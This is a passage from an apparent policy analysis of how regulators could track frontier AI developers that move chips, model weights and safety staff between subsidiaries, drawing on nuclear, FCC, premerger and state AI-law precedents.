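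Larger penalties are possible. The hotel company Marriott admitted in February 2017 that it had bought Starwood without consent to take over Starwood's radio licences. The standard penalty for an unauthorised transfer was $8,000, but several companies held the licences and each should have applied. The total came to more than $500,000, according to National Law Review's *FCC Fines Private Licensee*. The complicated corporate structure increased the penalty, whereas under many of the AI rules such a structure only makes a transfer harder to find. América Móvil's owners, the Slim family, had earlier prompted a $1.1 million settlement by repeatedly buying more shares than the FCC had approved, according to TV Technology's *Carlos Slim Family to Pay $1.1 Million for Owning Too Much Stock*.

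The most serious sanction is the loss of the licence, which a company that depends on it has much more reason to fear than a $16,000 fine. In January 2026 the FCC (2026) questioned whether the proposed new controller of a group of broadcast stations was already running them without approval and had misled officials about this. It also questioned whether he was qualified to hold a licence.

### What depends on a fixed plant or a frequency

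A reactor stays where it is, NRC inspectors can visit it, and only one company can operate it at a time. Similarly, two stations using the same radio frequency in the same area would interfere with each other, and one of them would probably complain. This helps to enforce the transfer rules, because an unapproved owner can't easily use a reactor or a frequency in secret, whereas the owner of a copied set of model weights can easily use them in secret.

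Nuclear material is the nearest nuclear equivalent to model weights, since both can be moved. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Inalienability of licenses* applies the same consent rule to the right to possess certain nuclear material. But a company that hands over uranium has measurably less of it afterwards, while a developer that sends its weights to a sister company still has all of them. An AI licence would therefore have to cover possession of the weights, and treat giving a copy to another legal entity as a transfer even if the developer kept its own. A strict version of this rule would require consent whenever a developer stored a model with a new cloud provider, so it would need an exception for providers that cannot use the weights.

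The NRC could let Exelon complete its spin-off before deciding on the hearing requests, because the reactors would still be there if it later reversed its approval. An AI regulator could not safely do this with a transfer of model weights, because the buyer might keep a copy after losing its right to the model. The regulator would have to settle objections first, which would lengthen the review.

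Nine months is already a long time for an AI developer, whose best model may be out of date by the end of the review and whose lender or buyer may have lost interest. If a developer is running out of money and needs a merger within weeks, a slow review could cause the loss of safety staff that the regulator wanted to prevent. The FCC's approach would be quicker, with full review for a new controller and a notice for everything else.

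However, the FCC's list of pro forma changes would be a poor fit for AI. Reincorporating a carrier abroad does not move its American network, so notifying the FCC 30 days afterwards does little harm. If Model Company reincorporated abroad and took its weights and staff with it, the same notice would arrive after they had left. The FCC also assumes that ultimate control is what matters, but Parent could keep control of Model Company and still take away its safety committee's power to stop a release. An AI version would need to require approval for relocations and for changes in who holds that power, even when the owner stays the same.

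The financial tests would need more work. The NRC accepted that Constellation's revenue would cover its costs, but many AI developers lose money and depend on investors. A regulator could accept a parent's guarantee or cash set aside in advance. If a developer failed, somebody would have to guard or delete its weights and answer for models already in use, though there would be no radioactive site to clean up. The NRC has a formula for decommissioning costs based on decades of experience with reactors, but no comparable formula exists for closing down an AI developer.

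The competence test would carry over best to AI. It was easy to meet in Exelon's case because the same company kept running the plants. It would have been much harder for Inflection AI, which kept its models after most of its staff left for Microsoft. If Inflection had sold the weights, the new owner would have had to show who would assess the models' risks. But Inflection made no transfer that would have counted as a licence transfer, and its ultimate owners stayed in place, so a rule that applied only to licence transfers would have missed the loss of its staff. The licence would also have to require the holder to stay competent and to report when key people left.

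## The designs compared on one hypothetical restructuring

A large AI developer could sell its chips, license its weights abroad, hand its safety team to another company and spin off the chips, all within three months and without having to tell any AI regulator beforehand. Some authorities would hear about parts of this afterwards, but none about all of it.

### Four moves in 90 days

The developer in this example, California Company, has its headquarters in San Francisco and earned $2 billion last year. It has trained a closed model with more than 10^26 operations and sells access to it in New York and the EU. It has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. A British subsidiary develops AI for cyber security. The company's shares are not publicly traded, and nobody holds enough of them to control it. Day 0 is 1 March 2027, two months after New York's law takes effect.

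- **Day 0.** California Company sells 120,000 chips to Lease Company, a special-purpose company that it owns, and leases them back. The chips stay in the United States.
- **Day 30.** It gives another subsidiary, Irish Company, a non-exclusive licence to its weights and copies them to a server in Dublin.
- **Day 60.** It moves its 80 safety staff to a third subsidiary, Safety Company, which also takes over the power to stop a release.
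- **Day 90.** It distributes Lease Company's shares to its own shareholders. The lease continues.

Every move could have an ordinary commercial motive. For example, European customers may want a European supplier, and a separate safety company might be more independent. But by day 90, California Company owns none of its main chips, employs none of its safety staff and shares its weights with a company in another country.

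The first table applies the rules described so far, assuming they stay as they were in early December 2026. Its entries are interpretations.

| Rule | Which move triggers it? | When notice is due | Who learns | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York disclosure statement | Probably none, because a licence does not change the model's owner | At the next two-yearly renewal | DIGIT | All four moves |
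| New York and California safety frameworks | Day 60, if the framework names who can stop a release | Up to 30 days after the framework changes | Anyone who reads the website | The chip sale, licence and spin-off |
| EU Code of Practice | Day 60, if the framework's account of responsibility changes | Within five business days after the company confirms the new text | The AI Office | The chip sale, licence and spin-off |
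| EU AI Act, Article 52 | None, because the model met the threshold earlier | Never | Nobody | All four moves |
| EU tax disclosure | Day 30, probably | By day 60 at the latest | Ireland's tax authority, then the other 26 by day 152 | The chip sale, safety move and spin-off |
| US export controls | Day 30, but only if Commerce has ordered a licence for this model | Before the copy leaves | Commerce | The other three moves |
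| US premerger notice | None | Never | Nobody | All four moves |
| UK investment screening | None, because no shares in the British business change hands | Never, unless ministers call in a transfer of assets used in Britain | Nobody | All four moves |
| EU Digital Markets Act | None, because the company is not a gatekeeper | Never | Nobody | All four moves |
| Company registers | The formation of each new company | On formation | Anyone who looks | What each company holds |
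| Securities filings | None, because the shares are not publicly traded | Never | Nobody | All four moves |

The second table covers rules written for other entities, and one rule that the US government never adopted, as if each applied to California Company.

| Design | Which move triggers it? | When notice is due | Who learns | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreement with California | Day 60 | In advance, with no set number of days | The attorney general | The chip sale, licence and spin-off |
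| Quarterly compute reports | Day 0, because Lease Company acquires a large cluster | Before the sale, then every quarter | Commerce | Possibly the safety move |
| Nuclear licence transfer | All four, if a licence covered chips, weights and safety powers | Before each move; Exelon waited 264 days for consent | The licensing authority | Staff who leave without a transfer |
| FCC transfer for an international carrier | All four, on the same assumption | Within 30 days afterwards, or before day 90 if the spin-off changes who is in control | The licensing authority | Shifts of power without a transaction |
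| China's rules on outbound investment and technology | Day 30, probably | Before the transfer | Chinese investment and export officials | The chip sale, safety move and spin-off |

The chips change hands twice, and no rule in force requires anyone to report either transfer to an authority. US premerger law does not cover the sale because one parent owns both companies. It does not cover the spin-off either, because *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 18a* (2011) exempts share acquisitions that leave the buyer's percentage stake the same. Someone with 3% of California Company already held 3% of Lease Company indirectly and now holds it directly.

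Small changes in the paperwork would change these results. If California Company had assigned the weights to Irish Company instead of licensing them, it would have had to renew its statement in New York. If it had also put its British subsidiary under a new holding company, it would have needed the UK government's approval. In the restructuring as described, the first government official to read about the licence may be an Irish tax official, and the AI Office could not look up the report.

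### A possible duty

A rule written for restructurings could fill most of these gaps. It might apply to large frontier developers and to any company that takes over their compute, weights or safety work, with terms like these:

1. The developer must notify the authority when another legal entity gains the right to use, sell or switch off at least 10% of its compute, receives a copy of a frontier model's weights, or takes over its safety staff or the power to stop a release. A change of control or a move of headquarters abroad also counts.
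2. Transfers within any 12 months count together, and moves that belong to one plan count as one transfer.
3. Notice is due 30 days before a transfer that leaves the group or the country, or that moves the power to stop a release. For other transfers, it is due within 10 days afterwards.
4. Each notice names the entities on both sides, what moves and where it goes, and one responsible officer at each entity.
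5. The developer keeps each of its safety duties until the recipient has accepted that duty in writing.

The numbers are only illustrations, and each term involves a choice.

#### Function or legal form

The triggers in the first term depend on what a company can do after a transfer, regardless of the type of contract. Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI is the best argument for this approach, because Microsoft took on most of Inflection's staff and gained use of its models without buying the company. OpenAI's agreement with California also supports this approach, because its list of events omits asset sales and licences.

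Triggers based on legal form are easier to apply because an assignment has a date and a signature, while lawyers can argue for months about who has the power to stop a release. The FCC deals with this by testing for actual control and listing some transactions that it presumes leave control unchanged. An AI rule could similarly list assignments, leases, licences and services contracts as examples. It would also need the exception for cloud providers that store weights but cannot use them.

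#### Adding up small steps

Without the second term, California Company could transfer 9% of its chips each month and move 99% of them in eleven months without any single transfer reaching the 10% threshold. US premerger law prevents a similar workaround by counting what a buyer and its affiliates already hold. The FCC's certificate, which covers all of a carrier's earlier pro forma transfers, is the closest precedent for a series of reorganisations.

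The part about a single plan matters more in this example. If California Company's board approved all four moves together, one notice would be due on 30 January 2027, a month before the chip sale. If the board decided on each separately, the authority would hear about the licence by day 0, the chip sale by day 10, the safety move by day 30 and the spin-off by day 60. Boards might therefore avoid recording that they had a plan, leaving officials to infer one from the timing.

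#### Before or after

Manus is the main example supporting prior notice, because it and Meta had already begun to combine when China ordered them to separate. In 1976, the US Congress was also worried that mergers could be hard to undo. A House report, quoted in the Fifth Circuit's *Mattox v. Federal Trade Commission* (1985), warned of companies' assets, technology and management becoming "hopelessly and irreversibly scrambled together".

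New York already requires health-care companies to notify the state's health department at least 30 days before closing a material transaction, according to LexBlog. The department that runs DIGIT is stricter with virtual-currency businesses. *Material change to business*, a section of the N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs., requires them to get the department's written approval before introducing a materially new product or materially changing an existing one. Because that rule covers products, it is a better precedent for the department's role than for a rule on ownership.

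For transfers that change little except the name on a contract, the FCC's model of requiring notice afterwards is better than an outright exemption like the one the UK plans, because it would keep the authority's records up to date.

#### What the notice contains

A renewed disclosure statement in New York might not mention the transfer that made it necessary, and the EU's standard tax form had no compulsory field for a non-EU country. A useful form would therefore have compulsory fields for both entities, every country that will hold a copy of the weights, who can run or switch off the chips, and who can stop a release before and after the move. It would also cover how many safety staff are moving and how many are staying. The health department's form covers the parties' finances, structure, ownership and leadership. An AI regulator could do without the price, which companies often most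 want to keep secret.

The form's designers would have to decide whether the notice period starts when a company files an incomplete notice. It does not under OpenAI's agreement, but it can under US premerger law if the company explains what is missing. The premerger rule seems better because companies sometimes cannot know every fact a month ahead. An AI authority could then require the final details shortly before closing, as the NRC did for Exelon's spin-off.

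#### A named officer

New York already makes developers name three contacts, but their job is to receive official inquiries. An officer who signs the notice would have to find out whether it is true. Exelon's applicants had to give their final details under oath. An officer on each side should sign because, as xAI's history shows, a signature on behalf of the group would not establish which company was responsible. The officer for the safety team should be someone who can stop a release, or the notice should name the person who can.

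#### Duties that continue until someone accepts them

This term comes mainly from xAI's merger with SpaceX, which left it unclear who was responsible for xAI's safety framework. A clause in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds to the problem because it leaves a large frontier developer free to argue that another person or entity may be responsible for harm from its model. After day 60, California Company could blame Safety Company, which has never trained a model and so has no duties under the Act.

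If California Company's duties continued until Safety Company accepted them, it would at least remain answerable to the regulator. It would also be answerable for work it no longer had the staff to do, so it would have a strong reason to get Safety Company's acceptance before the move. If the old company disappears in a merger, the surviving company should take on the duties automatically.

However, a shell company with no money could sign a written acceptance. The authority could guard against this by refusing acceptances from companies without enough staff or funds, much as the NRC checks a new licence holder. That would turn part of the duty to notify into a requirement for prior consent. A milder option is to make the developer guarantee the recipient's duties for a few years.

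DIGIT might be able to use its existing power to make rules to require reports after a transfer, but binding a recipient that has not trained a model would probably need a change to the Act.

### Sharing notices and keeping them secret

Notifying one authority does not automatically notify the others, and some laws forbid sharing. In 1984 Texas's attorney general asked the FTC for the premerger filings on Chevron's merger with Gulf and promised to keep them confidential. The FTC refused, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal in 1985. Under premerger law, filings may not be "made public", and the court accepted that a state attorney general is part of the public for this purpose. It suggested that Congress may have wanted to avoid discouraging prompt and complete filings, and to leave enforcement against the largest mergers to federal authorities.

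The agencies can still use the filings in legal proceedings and give them to Congress. The FTC's *Formal Interpretation No. 10* notes that neither the statute nor the commission's rules require advance notice to the company that submitted the filings.

Several states have avoided the ruling by requiring companies to send them a copy of their federal filing. California enacted such a law, SB 25, in February 2026, after Washington and Colorado. Gibson Dunn's *California Adopts Premerger Notification Law* (2026) explains that the law applies to federal filings made from 1 January 2027 and adds no waiting period. The copy is due within one business day, according to Hooper Lundy's *California Enacts SB 25* (2026). The law covers companies based in California and those with annual sales there of at least a set amount, currently $26.78 million, according to Milbank's *California Passes “Mini-HSR”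 Act* (2026).

If an outside buyer acquired California Company, California's attorney general would therefore receive the papers almost at once. He would receive nothing about the four moves, because there would be no federal filing to copy. But the same method would work for a duty to notify regulators of AI restructurings. A company could send one notice to every authority on a list, so officials would not have to decide whether they may pass it on.

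Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, but lets authorities within the EU exchange it. They may share it with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality, and the Commission is not known to have one with California or New York. If Safety Company's new role appeared in a framework sent to the AI Office, American officials might have to wait for the public version.

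The two states' AI laws differ in what officials may share and with whom. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". That phrase probably does not cover a New York agency, and the provision does not include quarterly summaries of internal risk. New York's DIGIT may send both incident reports and internal-risk summaries to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include California's. Neither provision mentions disclosure statements or restructurings, so a new duty would need its own sharing clause.

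#### What companies may withhold

Both state laws let a developer redact documents it publishes, but that permission would not obviously extend to a summary sent to the state. The developer must keep the full text for five years.

California Company could reasonably redact the exact location of its Dublin server, but it would find it much harder to argue that the name of the company that can stop a release is a trade secret. But state officials do not automatically receive the unredacted framework, so they might not know that the redacted passage names anyone. A notification duty could avoid this by requiring a full notice to the authority and, after closing, a short public entry with the names of the entities and the date.

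### Checks that do not rely on the company

A company that wants to hide a transfer will not report it, so the authority needs other sources. Compute providers could report new customers, and advisers without a duty of professional secrecy could report planned transfers. Both might miss one engineer copying the model weights, but other employees might notice.

SB 53 lets the safety staff it covers report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the developer poses a specific and substantial danger or has broken the Act. An employee who claims retaliation must show only that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*,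 welcomed the secure channel for raising concerns and the required workplace notices of employees' rights.

SB 53's whistleblower protection fits restructurings poorly. None of California Company's four moves violates the Act, so a researcher who reported one would have to show that it was dangerous to be protected. Finance and legal staff are likely to hear of a spin-off first, but SB 53 does not cover them. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but there would be no violation to report. A notification duty would help because failing to notify would be a violation that employees could report.

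The move on day 60 weakens the protection further, because SB 53's ban on retaliation would not bind Safety Company, though the general law might. But California Company probably could not use the services contract to silence the researchers, because SB 53 forbids developers to make contracts that prevent a covered employee from making these reports, and it does not specify which company must employ that person. New York's law has no whistleblower protections, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* points out.

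Auditors can examine records that employees never see. Illinois will require independent audits of AI developers' compliance from 2027, Infobae reported. An auditor who checks compliance with a safety framework may have no reason to ask which subsidiaries hold the weights. If the law required notice of transfers, the auditor could compare the notices with server logs, payrolls and leases. The logs would show the copy sent to Dublin unless someone had altered them. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer may be reluctant to challenge it, so the authority should at least be able to reject the developer's choice.

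New York has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that could provide another check. According to Infobae, the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. Its staff could ask the person named in a framework whether she can still stop a release and who employs her. Members of the public can also report suspected safety incidents to DIGIT, as WRFA noted, but a restructuring is not a safety incident.

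### Objections to a general duty

Preparing notices should cost companies of this size little. The European Commission's highest estimate for its tax rule works out at about €22,000 a report. At that rate, 20 notices a year would cost California Company €440,000, or roughly 0.02% of its revenue, ignoring the exchange rate. Delay is a more serious problem. A developer that needs to sell chips to an outside investor to pay its staff may not be able to wait 30 days. US premerger law lets the agencies end the waiting period early, and an AI authority would need a similar power, perhaps with a same-day procedure for companies close to insolvency.

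Companies also have good reason to fear leaks, because news of a planned spin-off could move a listed developer's share price or attract a rival bidder. According to the Fifth Circuit, Senator Hruska argued when Congress wrote the premerger rules that secrecy would keep companies from being harmed by what they submitted. An AI rule could copy that secrecy, except that the AI authority should publish nothing until the deal closes. Under the premerger rules, the US agencies must publish a notice in the Federal Register when they end a waiting period early, which reveals that a deal is coming.

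In New York, this secrecy would require a new exemption from the freedom of information law. Sending each notice to several authorities also increases the risk of a leak. Limiting access to staff with a specific need to know, as California does for internal-risk reports, would reduce that risk. But secrecy would also mean that employees and outside experts who had not heard of a plan could not warn the authority about it.

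In most of the audited countries, officials analysed far fewer reports than they received under the EU's tax rule, but frontier AI is a much smaller field. The US government estimated that at most 15 companies would file its compute reports. Even if each sent 20 notices a year, there would be only 300, or about six a week. The number could grow quickly if cautious lawyers reported every backup copy, so the rule should let companies report routine copies made within the corporate group in a single quarterly list.

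It is less certain that the regulator could use even 300 notices. New York has budgeted $10.4 million for staff and computer systems to implement its law but has not said how large DIGIT will be, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. Money need not limit DIGIT's work, because the department can charge developers for its running costs. A lack of expertise may, because people who understand both corporate contracts and model weights can earn far more at the companies they would supervise. OpenAI's agreement partly addresses this problem by letting California's attorney general hire outside experts at the Foundation's expense.

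A small office can still make good use of prior notice, provided the law does not require it to approve each transfer. An official could check the notice about Safety Company against the published framework, ask who would pay the 80 staff and tell the attorney general if the answers did not match. These tasks might take a few days. Deciding whether the move was wise would take much longer, but the duty described here would not require it.
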